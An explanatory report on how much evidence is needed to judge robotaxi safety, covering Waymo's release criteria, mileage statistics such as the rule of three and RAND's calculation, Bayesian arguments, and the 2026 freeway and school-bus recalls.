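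The standard also requires companies to keep testing the safety case after release, using safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim. In the school-bus example, the company might set a limit of one illegal pass per 10,000 encounters for the second claim. If the cars exceed that limit, the claim is false and the company must find out why, even if no child has been hurt.

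Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as injuries. Leading indicators count events that tend to come before harm, such as braking late for a bus. Engine shutdowns are a leading indicator in this sense, and the FAA counts them before it lets twin-engine airliners fly far from an airport. UL 4600 does not let a company rely on lagging indicators alone.

*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) points out that a claim can be false while its indicator stays within the limit, and that a large safety case has too many claims to monitor them all. It proposes a second layer of monitoring that would raise an alarm whenever a crash happened without earlier warning from the leading indicators.

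Deployment volume affects how quickly a company has to react. If a new fault injures someone once every 10 million miles, a company whose fleet drives 100,000 miles a week has about two years, on average, to find it before the first injury. At 4 million miles a week, it has two and a half weeks. A larger fleet therefore needs better monitoring to be equally well managed.

### How Waymo approves a release

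*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Waymo employees, lists the twelve criteria Waymo uses to decide whether a release is ready.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily someone could attack the system, and with what consequences |
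| Verification and validation | Whether the system meets its written requirements |
| Collision avoidance testing | How it handles conflicts that other road users start |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and slow driving |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
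| High-severity assessment | Performance in situations likely to cause serious injury |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each known bug |
| Risk management | Whether staff have reviewed and resolved the remaining risks on time |
| Field safety | Whether monitoring on the road catches new dangers |

Waymo uses past driving most directly to predict collision risk. It combines collisions and near misses from testing and earlier service with simulations of how such events could have turned out, then compares the predicted crash rate with a human benchmark. For collision avoidance, it uses a stricter standard, a model of a sober, attentive driver. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who caused it, and 82% when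 it replaced the other driver.

The specialists responsible for each method report to a committee of senior managers, which makes a recommendation to a Safety Board. The board weighs the twelve results together rather than adding them into a score, though Favarò and colleagues report that a single event has sometimes been enough to block a release.

The board also sets the maximum number of miles that the fleet may drive with the new software, and divides them among cities. Suppose it expects one serious injury per 20 million miles but can't rule out one per 2 million. At the higher rate, the expected number of serious injuries would be 0.5 if the board allowed 1 million miles at first, and ten if it allowed 20 million. Waymo limits volume to control risk, and raises the limit when the board is confident enough. An outsider who sees Waymo's mileage rise learns something about the board's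 confidence, but can't tell how good its judgement is or how much risk it will accept.

Favarò and colleagues give no numerical targets for Waymo's published criteria. They argue that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. The criteria show that Waymo considers blocked roads and traffic violations as well as crashes, but not how many of each it would tolerate.

### A test that needs no deployment

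Outsiders can also test a system before it carries any passengers. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test of Autoware, an open-source automated driving system, at the University of Michigan. The researchers used no knowledge of how the software worked.

They began with something like a driving test, covering 14 competencies such as following another car, turning left across traffic and stopping for pedestrians. For each competency they simulated dozens of situations of varying difficulty and ran each one three times. A single collision meant failure. Autoware passed 6 of the 14. It did well at pedestrian crossings, but in 79% of runs it hit pedestrians who crossed elsewhere. This is a serious weakness, since Elaine Herzberg was crossing away from a crosswalk when Uber's car killed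 her.

The other test estimated a crash rate. Liu and colleagues simulated the streets of the university's test site and filled them with traffic modelled on real drivers. In the simulation, human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's crash data. Crashes that rare would take too long to study, so the researchers made the other cars behave dangerously more often than real drivers do, and corrected for this afterwards:

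weight of a crash = probability of the dangerous behaviour in real traffic ÷ its probability in the test

If real drivers make a certain mistake once in 100,000 opportunities and the simulated ones make it once in 100, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. After about 3,500 laps, the researchers estimated that Autoware would crash 3.01 times per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. They also found faults they hadn't been told to look for. For example, in one roundabout, Autoware sometimes got stuck after steering around a car that had edged into its path. Its developers fixed this after the researchers reported it.

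The result shows that outsiders can identify a very unsafe system without exposing the public to it. But Autoware was an easy case, because at that rate it would crash about once every 330 miles, and even a short road trial would have revealed the problem. The method would be far more valuable for a system close to the human crash rate, where ordinary testing takes millions of miles, but the researchers have not yet shown that it works there.

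They also gave Autoware the true positions of everything around it, so they tested its decisions but not its perception. Such a test would have missed the classification errors in Uber's crash.

### Why a better average is not enough

Koopman accepts that robotaxis should crash no more often than human drivers, but considers this only one of several requirements. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* describes a hypothetical in which automated cars replace all human drivers and US road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every one of the 10,000 is a child in a school-zone crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. Koopman doubts that anyone would call these cars acceptably safe, despite the large improvement in average safety.

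The example combines two of his objections. One is that a lower total can hide risk being shifted onto particular people, such as children or road workers. Waymo's data show little sign of this for pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. Injury crashes involving each group are more than 80% below the human benchmark. But the data don't show whether a smaller group, such as children near school buses, faces a higher risk.

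Koopman's other objection is that a good overall record does not excuse careless driving. A person who runs a red light can't defend themselves by pointing to years without a crash. He wants a robotaxi to behave at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver in each situation, and he wants the company to keep it out of any situation where it can't yet do that.

US recalls work in a similar way. Regulators look for a specific defect that poses an unreasonable risk, and have not traditionally weighed it against the vehicle's overall record. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had illegally passed school buses, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports, although the cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Koopman imagines the opposite case, a fleet that drives like an average 18-year-old. It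 would make the roads more dangerous, but regulators might find no particular defect to recall. He therefore wants a company to meet standards for both specific defects and overall safety, along with others such as defensive driving, compliance with industry safety standards and no increase in the total harm from transport.

An average can also credit the driving software for the benefits of the car's other safety equipment. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, describe automated cars with 10% fewer deaths than the human average, entirely because they have automatic emergency braking. A person driving the same car would be safer than the computer. Such equipment is unlikely to explain much of Waymo's advantage, because the advantage was almost as large when Swiss Re's insurance data compared Waymo with newer cars.

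The main objection to Koopman's approach is that it could lead to more deaths. In his own example, a regulator who banned the cars would give up a reduction of 30,000 deaths a year. A reader of his newsletter asked whether rare failures were worth accepting if far fewer people died overall. Koopman replied that society will in practice judge robotaxis incident by incident, and conceded that this may not be best on purely utilitarian grounds. His answer is a prediction about public acceptance and doesn't show that accepting those failures would be wrong.

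In most real cases, though, a company can fix the fault or avoid the dangerous situation without giving up the whole service. Keeping robotaxis away from school buses at certain hours, for example, would lose only a small part of their benefit. Koopman's requirements are hardest to defend when a company can neither fix a fault nor avoid the situation but the cars would still save many lives.

### When the safety case is wrong

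People who put more trust in the driving record reply that a safety case is only as reliable as the people who write it. UL 4600 defines a system as safe if its remaining risk is acceptable according to its safety case, and Koopman and Widen acknowledge in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that this gives those writing the case latitude to decide what "safe" means. Waymo separates the people who write the safety case from those who run the tests and has another reviewer check for bias, but all of them work for the company.

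Operators can also fail to imagine a danger, or believe they have fixed one when they have not. Cameras on Austin's school buses recorded Waymo's cars passing them illegally even after the recall, according to Education Week (2026). Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, called the episode "a collapse of Waymo's safety argument". Waymo's engineers had approved the software, but driving on real roads showed they were wrong. No internal review could have provided the same check, because the children, buses and traffic on those roads were not limited to situations the engineers had thought to test.

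But someone still has to observe the failure, and this one did not show up in the crash rate. Austin had installed the cameras to catch human drivers, and Koopman suspects that Waymo's cars made the same mistake unnoticed in places without cameras.

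## How much driving is needed to measure rare, severe harm

Waymo's 271.3 million rider-only miles are enough to show that its cars have far fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, but not enough to show whether they have fewer fatal ones. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 58 serious-injury crashes by Waymo's benchmark, and about 3 deaths at the US national rate. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would almost never have only 3 serious-injury crashes by chance, but it could easily have 2 deaths instead of 3.

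### The Poisson model and the rule of three

Statisticians usually model rare events with the Poisson distribution, which assumes that the events happen independently and at a constant average rate. If a fleet drives n miles and averages λ crashes per mile, then:

probability of exactly k crashes = e^(−λn) × (λn)^k ÷ k!

If a fleet's true crash rate is λ per mile, the expected number of crashes in n miles is λn. The probability of no crashes is e^(−λn), which is 5% when λn is about 3. So if a fleet drives n miles without a crash, we can say with 95% confidence that its true rate is below about 3/n, because at any higher rate the chance of no crashes would have been less than 5%. This is called the rule of three. For example, after 3 million miles without a crash, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 per million miles.

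The probability that the rate is below the bound depends on both the driving data and how plausible a low rate was before the driving began, so "95% confidence" does not mean that this probability is 95%.

The rule can make robotaxis look safer than they are, because the cars in a fleet share software and a bad update could cause several deaths before anyone stopped it. A clean record is weaker evidence against such rare disasters than against ordinary crashes. Suppose a fleet would average 3 deaths over some distance, with half of them in clusters of five. It would then average 1.5 single deaths and 0.3 clusters, which gives it a 17% chance of having no deaths, instead of the 5% chance it would have if every death occurred separately.

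### RAND's calculation

In 2016, Google's self-driving fleet, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far a fleet would have to go to prove its safety by driving alone. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the rule of three gives:

miles needed without a death = 3.0 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million ≈ 275 million

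A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) noted that no known fleet was that large. Waymo had driven more than 220 million miles by the end of March 2026 and added about 50 million in the next quarter. At that pace, it would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months.

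Any death raises the number of miles required. After one death, the fleet has to drive about 435 million miles, the distance over which human drivers would be expected to have 4.74 deaths. A fleet with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of driving that far with one death or none. Two deaths raise the distance to about 580 million miles, and three to about 710 million.

Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles for more demanding claims and for more common kinds of harm.

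| What the fleet has to show with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher than the human rate, if it has no such events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Its rate is below the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

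The mileage in the last row would give the fleet an 80% chance of passing the test. For deaths, that is 11 billion miles, which would take 55 years at Waymo's current pace. A 50% chance would take 5 billion miles. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, an 80% chance would take 215 billion miles, or more than 1,000 years at the same pace.

Large improvements are much easier to demonstrate. A fleet with 90% fewer deaths than human drivers would have about a 92% chance of at most one death in 435 million miles, few enough to show that its death rate was lower than theirs.

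Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety", because existing fleets could not cover these distances before the cars went on sale. Waymo has since driven almost 275 million miles, but largely by running a public taxi service, so passengers and other road users bore the risk while it gathered the evidence.

### Waymo's fatal crashes

Waymo's cars had been in three fatal crashes by late August 2026, according to Metzger's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026), published by Westword. All three Waymos were empty, and none was considered at fault. Two of the crashes are the ones described earlier, in which a speeding driver hit one Waymo from behind and a motorcyclist hit another. The earliest of the three happened in San Francisco in January 2025, according to Humanoid Liability.

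The third was in Dallas in August 2026. Police said a car hit a man crossing the street outside a crosswalk and pushed him into an oncoming Waymo (FOX 4, *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*). The Waymo had slowed down, according to Alvarez's *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (2026).

The count may have risen since. On 16 November, a driver travelling at speed hit a stopped Waymo in Phoenix and was left in critical condition, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*.

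Only the first two fatal crashes fall within the 271.3 million miles. The Dallas crash came later and was outside the five areas that make up the total. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have about 3.0 deaths over that distance. A fleet with the same rate would have two or fewer about 43% of the time. The 95% range for Waymo runs from 92% fewer deaths than human drivers to 2.4 times as many.

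With two deaths, Waymo needs about 580 million miles to show that its rate is no higher than the national one. If it had no more fatal crashes and kept driving 50 million miles a quarter, it would reach that total around the end of 2027. But its cars have so far been in one fatal crash per 136 million miles, and each additional fatal crash would add about 130 million miles to the requirement. If its true rate is one per 136 million miles, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives about 1.6 billion miles, which Waymo would not reach until 2033 at its present pace.

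The national rate is also a rough benchmark because it covers freeways, motorcycles and trucks, and counts people killed rather than vehicles involved in fatal crashes. Waymo has published a matched benchmark for fatal crashes but does not yet use it.

Two fatal crashes are also more than one would expect if Waymo had reduced deaths as much as serious-injury crashes. A 95% reduction from the national rate would leave 0.15 expected deaths and about a 1% chance of two or more. The national rate may be too low a baseline for the streets Waymo uses. Waymo's software may also prevent many of the crashes it could cause but do little when another driver hits a stationary Waymo from behind, which would fit Waymo's smaller advantage in rear-end collisions.

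Counting only deaths that Waymo's driving caused would leave none, according to the published accounts, but the human rate would also have to exclude drivers who were not at fault. If that lowered the human rate to 0.7 per 100 million miles (an invented figure), Waymo would need to drive about 430 million miles without causing a death.

### What the same miles show about more common harm

The table applies the same statistics to four outcomes. The human figures for deaths use the national rate, and those for the other outcomes use Waymo's matched benchmark.

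| Outcome over 271.3 million miles | Expected at human rates | Waymo's count | 95% range for Waymo's expected count | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 157 to 212 | 79% to 85% fewer |
| Any airbag deployed | 437 | 80 | 63 to 100 | 77% to 85% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 85% to 99% fewer |
| Death | 3.0 | 2 | 0.2 to 7.2 | 92% fewer to 2.4 times as many |

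The range for serious-injury crashes runs from 0.6 to 8.8 because the chance of three or more would be only 2.5% if the expected number were 0.6, and the chance of three or fewer would be only 2.5% if it were 8.8. The three serious-injury crashes probably include the two fatal ones, since the category includes deaths.

The gap between 3 and 58 serious-injury crashes is too large to be luck, so the main uncertainty is the benchmark. Even at the top of the range for Waymo's count, the benchmark would have to be more than six times too high for Waymo's cars to be no safer than human drivers. A large error is most likely in San Francisco, because Waymo's benchmark for all injury crashes there is 3.6 times the corrected IIHS figure. If its serious-injury benchmark for the city were too high by the same factor, human drivers would have about 35 serious-injury crashes overall instead of 58. Waymo's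 3 would still be 91% fewer, and at least 75% fewer at the top of the range.

Peter Bishop, a safety engineer at the consultancy Adelard, replied to RAND's report by suggesting that crash counts could stand in for deaths. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, Bishop (2016) pointed out that seat belts and airbags will keep crashes from becoming fatal whoever is driving. By his reading of RAND's graph, a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates, and 100 cars could together drive that far in a year.

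Injury crashes can stand in for serious-injury crashes only if the share that are serious stays the same, and Waymo's data indicate that this share can change a great deal. Serious-injury crashes make up 5.7% of injury crashes in the human benchmark but only 1.6% of Waymo's, or three out of 183. At the human share, Waymo would have had about 10, and the chance of three or fewer would be less than 1%. In this case, counting all injury crashes understates the improvement. The same method could equally hide a danger if a car rarely had minor crashes but occasionally failed to see a pedestrian while driving fast.

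### Testing software for very low failure rates

Aviation engineers faced a harder version of this problem in the 1990s (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022, *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*). Aviation rules require a catastrophic failure to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole life of an aircraft type, which means a probability of at most 1 in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying non-stop.

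Two 1993 papers, one by Butler and Finelli and the other by Littlewood and Strigini, argued that nobody could establish such a figure before an aircraft entered service. Engineers could not prove that complex software was free of faults, and they could not test it long enough to show that the remaining faults would almost never cause a disaster. A system with 100 times the permitted failure rate would have a 90% chance of completing a million hours of testing without a failure.

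Western aviation authorities ask whether the developer followed demanding engineering practices, not for statistical proof that the software meets the target. Britain's nuclear regulator wants evidence of good development and independent checks, including statistical testing. It can ask for statistics because each nuclear protection system has a less extreme target, and several systems guard the same plant.

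Strigini (2021) therefore described RAND's result as "not news". But matching human drivers is a less demanding standard than meeting aviation rules. At 25 miles per hour, the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 270 deaths per billion hours. A large robotaxi fleet might drive enough to measure a rate like that within a few years, but only after entering service.

### Adding what engineers knew beforehand

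RAND's calculation uses only the miles driven and ignores any information about how the car's makers designed and tested it. Bayesian statistics can include that information in the prior, which is an assessor's view, before the driving, of how probable different failure rates are. When the driving produces few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior, and an assessor who chooses a curve for mathematical convenience may make the prior too optimistic without noticing.

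Conservative Bayesian inference reduces this danger because it requires much less prior information. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, require only a statement such as "I am 90% confident that the cars meet their safety target". They then use the prior that gives the least favourable answer among all those that fit the statement.

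In their example, a company aims to make cars 100 times safer than human drivers, and an assessor wants to be 95% sure that they are at least as safe as human drivers. In the least favourable case, the cars either just meet the target or are very slightly worse than human drivers. Driving n miles without a death then changes the odds as follows:

odds after driving = odds before driving × e^((h − t)n)

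Here h is the human death rate per mile and t is the target rate. An assessor who starts 90% confident has odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so the driving only has to multiply the odds by 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. An assessor who starts 10% confident has odds of 1 to 9 and needs the driving to multiply them by 171.

| Confidence beforehand that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death to be 95% sure they are at least as safe |
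|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

An assessor who starts at even odds needs almost exactly RAND's 275 million miles. Strong engineering evidence can cut that by three-quarters, but only if it justifies starting at 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple backup system, which engineers can check by conventional methods, might justify such confidence. They also admit that nobody yet knows how to support priors strong enough for the safety levels people want from self-driving cars. One of them likewise writes in a later mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that strong claims remain hard to prove.

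For someone who was 90% confident beforehand that the car meets the target, a single death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The increase is so large because Zhao and colleagues allow for a car that has only one death in a million billion miles. If a car that meets the target might be that safe, a death is strong evidence that the car being tested doesn't meet it. This assumption would be a poor fit for Waymo's fatal crashes, since other drivers can hit any car on a public road. If even the best car would be in one fatal crash per 100 billion miles, the requirement after one death falls to about 710 million miles.

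Small doubts matter too. Strigini (2025) considers a system whose engineers are 90% sure that it has a 1 in 10 million chance of a mishap per mission. If they are wrong, the chance might be 1 in 100:

overall risk = 90% × 1/10,000,000 + 10% × 1/100 ≈ 1/1,000

The overall risk is about 10,000 times the claimed risk, and almost all of it comes from the 10% doubt. Safe operation can reduce that doubt quickly: after 1,000 missions without a mishap, a 1 in 100 risk is no longer plausible, and the overall risk falls to about 1 in 7 million. But if the engineers could be wrong by any amount, the system might have a risk of about 1 in 1,000, which 1,000 safe missions can't rule out. The overall risk could then still be as high as 1 in 25,000.

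### Building confidence in steps

Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, argue that only large-scale deployment can show with confidence that a self-driving car is safe enough, but that a company needs this confidence before it can justify deploying at that scale.

Starting with a small fleet partly solves this problem. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains how this works for airliners. An aircraft type might make 1,000 test flights before certification, while the Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million flights in service. At certification, regulators need to be confident only about the first six months with a few aircraft, rather than about all of those flights. If those six months are safe, they provide evidence to support the next six with a larger fleet.

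Bishop and colleagues calculate how much confidence each step deserves. They begin with P, the probability that the automated system has no fault that could cause a mishap. If it does have such a fault, they assume nothing about how often the fault causes trouble. Suppose the fleet has had no mishaps so far and the operator wants to drive k times as far again. The probability of doing so without a mishap is at least the lowest value of:

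(P + (1 − P) × x^(k+1)) ÷ (P + (1 − P) × x)

Here x is the probability that a faulty system would have got through the past driving by luck. If x is close to 0, the clean record almost rules out a fault, and if x is close to 1, a fault causes trouble so rarely that it will probably cause none over a similar distance. The worst case lies in between. If P is 82% and k is 1, the lowest value is 95%, at an x of about 0.48. An operator who was 82% sure at the start can therefore double its total driving with at most a 5% risk of a mishap.

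A growing fleet covers that distance sooner. The table shows how long an operator can continue after one year without a mishap, at the same 5% risk.

| Confidence at the start that there is no fault | Further driving allowed, compared with the past | Time with a constant fleet | Time with a fleet that adds cars steadily from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 times | 10 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 82% | 1 times | 1 year | 5 months |
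| 92% | 5 times | 5 years | 17 months |
| 95% | 100 times | 100 years | 9 years |

A company can use these figures to control its growth. In one of the paper's examples, an operator with 92% initial confidence runs 5 vehicles for two years and then adds 10 a month, which reduces the period it can be confident about to 10 months. If it adds only 3 a month for the first year of expansion, the period never falls below about 15 months.

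The 5% risk applies to each step, so an operator that keeps taking steps accepts more than 5% in total. But the total can never exceed the operator's initial doubt that the system is free of faults, because a system without faults never causes a mishap. For an operator that started 82% sure, that limit is 18%.

The method suits simple machines in controlled places, such as a self-driving truck in a mine. A robotaxi is too complex for anyone to have much confidence that it has no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues suggest starting from a weaker claim, that mishaps are too rare to matter over the distance in question, but this holds only for early driving. In their example, a company is 80% sure that its cars have at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and it accepts a 10% risk of a mishap. It could run one test car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third.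 The weaker claim is a good approximation for about a million kilometres.

Waymo is far beyond that stage, and its cars have been in fatal crashes. In the basic method, one mishap caused by the system proves that the system has a fault and removes all the confidence gained so far. Ordinary statistics work well again once a fleet has had many mishaps. Bishop and colleagues say they have not solved the problem of how to treat the period in between, when there have been a few. For deaths, Waymo is in that period now if crashes caused by other drivers count as mishaps. If they don't, it will enter that period with the first death its own driving causes.

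The calculation also assumes that the vehicle and the conditions in which it is used stay the same, but Waymo keeps changing its software and adding cities. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises more recent research in which safe operation before a change counts as evidence for the safety of the changed vehicle, if there is reason to believe the change was an improvement.

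## Whether a past record holds when software, roads and fleet size change

Waymo's cars drove their 271.3 million miles with past software on past roads, but regulators and passengers have to judge the next release, often in a new city or on a new kind of road. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, warns that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so its older miles may not be representative of the cars now in service.

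A fleet's harm per mile depends on what its cars meet and how well they handle it:

harm per mile = sum over all situations of (encounters per mile × average harm per encounter)

New roads change how often the cars meet each situation, and can add situations they have never met. New software changes the harm per encounter. Adding cars changes neither, but more of them can then fail at the same moment.

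An average can hide a very large change. Suppose roadworks lead to 0.01 injury crashes per million miles on city streets and 1 per million on freeways (both figures are invented). If Waymo moved a tenth of its driving to freeways and nothing else changed, its overall rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.77 injury crashes per million miles. Its advantage over the human benchmark would fall only from 82% to 80%, although road crews on freeways would face a hundred times the risk per mile that crews on city streets do.

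### The 2026 freeway restrictions

According to Sataua, Waymo's cars had driven themselves on freeways for years before the company opened freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025. A year later it offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The table shows the incidents that twice halted the service. The April and May entries come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed, and the November entries come from Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

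| Date in 2026 | What Waymo's cars did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix, six times | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the fleet learned of closures |
| 18 May | Drove between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area (seven cars) | Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled 3,871 cars for a software update |
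| 5 November | Entered a closed stretch of US 101 near Burlingame (three cars) | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited this as one reason for the order below |
| 6 November | Tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 (one car) | The DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November |

In May, the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding some other hazard on the freeway. Waymo's update improved recognition, changed the priorities and made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Every affected car had the update by 29 June. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reports that NHTSA dates the first freeway driving after the update to 25 June, and that passenger trips on freeways resumed on 29 July, starting in Phoenix.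 Gizmodo's *Waymo Returns to Freeways After Recall* quotes Waymo as saying that the return included "areas with construction".

The DMV's order followed about three months later. In *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, a spokesperson told KQED that Waymo's driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering zones where people were working. The restriction will stay in place until Waymo shows that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV gave no timetable.

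According to Potter, Waymo replied that the November incidents involved no collisions or injuries and called them "largely isolated". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo also stopped freeway trips in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority, to "evaluate our performance". The company kept testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel.

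Nobody could have detected this problem from Waymo's crash figures. The published comparison covers only surface streets, and adding freeways would not have revealed the problem because nobody was hurt. If one in ten of the 13 incidents in April and May had injured somebody, that would have added about one to the 183 injury crashes on Waymo's record.

The lack of injuries is also weak evidence that the incidents were harmless. After 16 incursions without an injury, the chance of injury per incursion could still be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence.

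Whether the incidents were "isolated" depends on how many freeway construction zones Waymo's cars passed through, a number Waymo has not published. In May, the company said that its cars passed through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. At that rate, thirteen incursions in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May would be about one in 29,000. But the 10,000 includes city streets, where cars drive slowly and closures look different, so outsiders can't calculate the failure rate on freeways.

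The months without a known incident after the July return were also weak evidence that the fix worked. Waymo's cars had entered freeway roadworks on three known days in roughly the first six months of passenger service. At that rate, there would be 1.6 such days in 14 weeks on average, with a 20% chance of none, so an ineffective fix could easily have looked successful until November.

The DMV did not compare Waymo's cars with human drivers, who also drive into roadworks, and its order may have drawbacks. Streets have more crashes per mile than freeways, and during the earlier halt some riders said they had switched to services such as Uber. But people working behind cones rely on drivers to stay out, and the problem recurred after Waymo had tried two sets of corrections. That recurrence is better evidence of how the cars will handle the next closure than their injury rate on city streets.

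In August, between the two halts, another California regulator, the CPUC, approved a larger service area that added Sacramento and San Diego, as Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*.

### A fault that arrived with an update

The school-bus episodes show how a software release can create a danger on roads where the cars already drive. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), also filed by Waymo, attributes them to a release dated 20 August 2025 that changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, the software in some cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus classified them as blocking it, and they drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

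Earlier releases also had the feature that avoids blocking buses, but it had not caused this behaviour. Waymo's cars were therefore testing a different response when they met school buses before August, however many they met.

Waymo released the software gradually and deployed it widely in mid-September. The first known violation came on 22 September, and police issued 12 citations linked to the fault between 25 September and 14 November. A small early release would probably not have revealed the fault. If 5% of the fleet (an illustrative figure) had run the new software for the first 26 days, the later citation rate would imply an average of 0.3 citations over that period and about a three-in-four chance of none.

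Waymo noticed that its cars were passing more school buses, found the cause in October and sent a correction to all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. No collisions had occurred. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before deciding on a recall. The correction removed the cause described in the recall report, but Austin's cameras recorded more illegal passes afterwards.

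In both the bus fault and the May freeway fault, the software followed a sensible rule, to keep out of a bus's way or to avoid a hazard, when a different rule should have taken priority. Miles in which the two rules never conflict provide almost no evidence about which one the car will follow when they do. A company can deliberately test such conflicts on a track or in simulation only if it anticipates them.

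Weather can expose faults in the same way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo cars that might slow for a flooded lane on a faster road but not stop. Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps pending a permanent fix, according to NHTSA. The Miami Herald (2026) reports that Waymo had paused service in several southern states because of flash floods. These restrictions reduce the risk by keeping cars away from water, so the miles driven under them are weak evidence of whether the software can now handle a flood.

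In January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. This case differs because collisions do enter the crash data, but it could add at most one crash to the 183 in the injury total. Assessing how the cars behave around schools would require a rate for nearby streets during school hours, which the published averages don't provide.

### Thousands of cars with one driver

Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently. Waymo's cars run nearly the same software, so when one misreads a row of cones, the next will probably misread it too.

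Suppose 4,000 human drivers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a certain mistake on any day. Together they will make about four of these mistakes a day, or 1,460 a year, so a week of observation is enough to estimate the rate. Suppose instead that a fleet of 4,000 robotaxis has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day that every car makes the mistake. The expected number is still 1,460 a year, but the fleet has a 69% chance of going a year without any.

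Doubling the robotaxi fleet would double the mileage but add no evidence about how often shared failures, which affect many cars at once, occur. For estimating that rate, the number of different days, software updates, storms and power cuts the fleet has operated through matters more than the number of miles it has driven.

Waymo's construction incidents were heavily clustered. If the 13 in April and May had fallen at random over 38 days, the chance of seven or more on any one day would be less than one in a million. Including November, 16 incursions happened on just four days, with one, five, seven and three. A standard correction for clustering gives the number of independent incidents that would measure the rate equally well:

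effective number = (total incidents)² ÷ sum of (incidents each day)² = 16² ÷ (1² + 5² + 7² + 3²) ≈ 3

Sixteen incidents are therefore about as useful for estimating the future rate as three independent ones would be. This leaves a large uncertainty in the estimate, whether it is used to criticize Waymo or to defend it.

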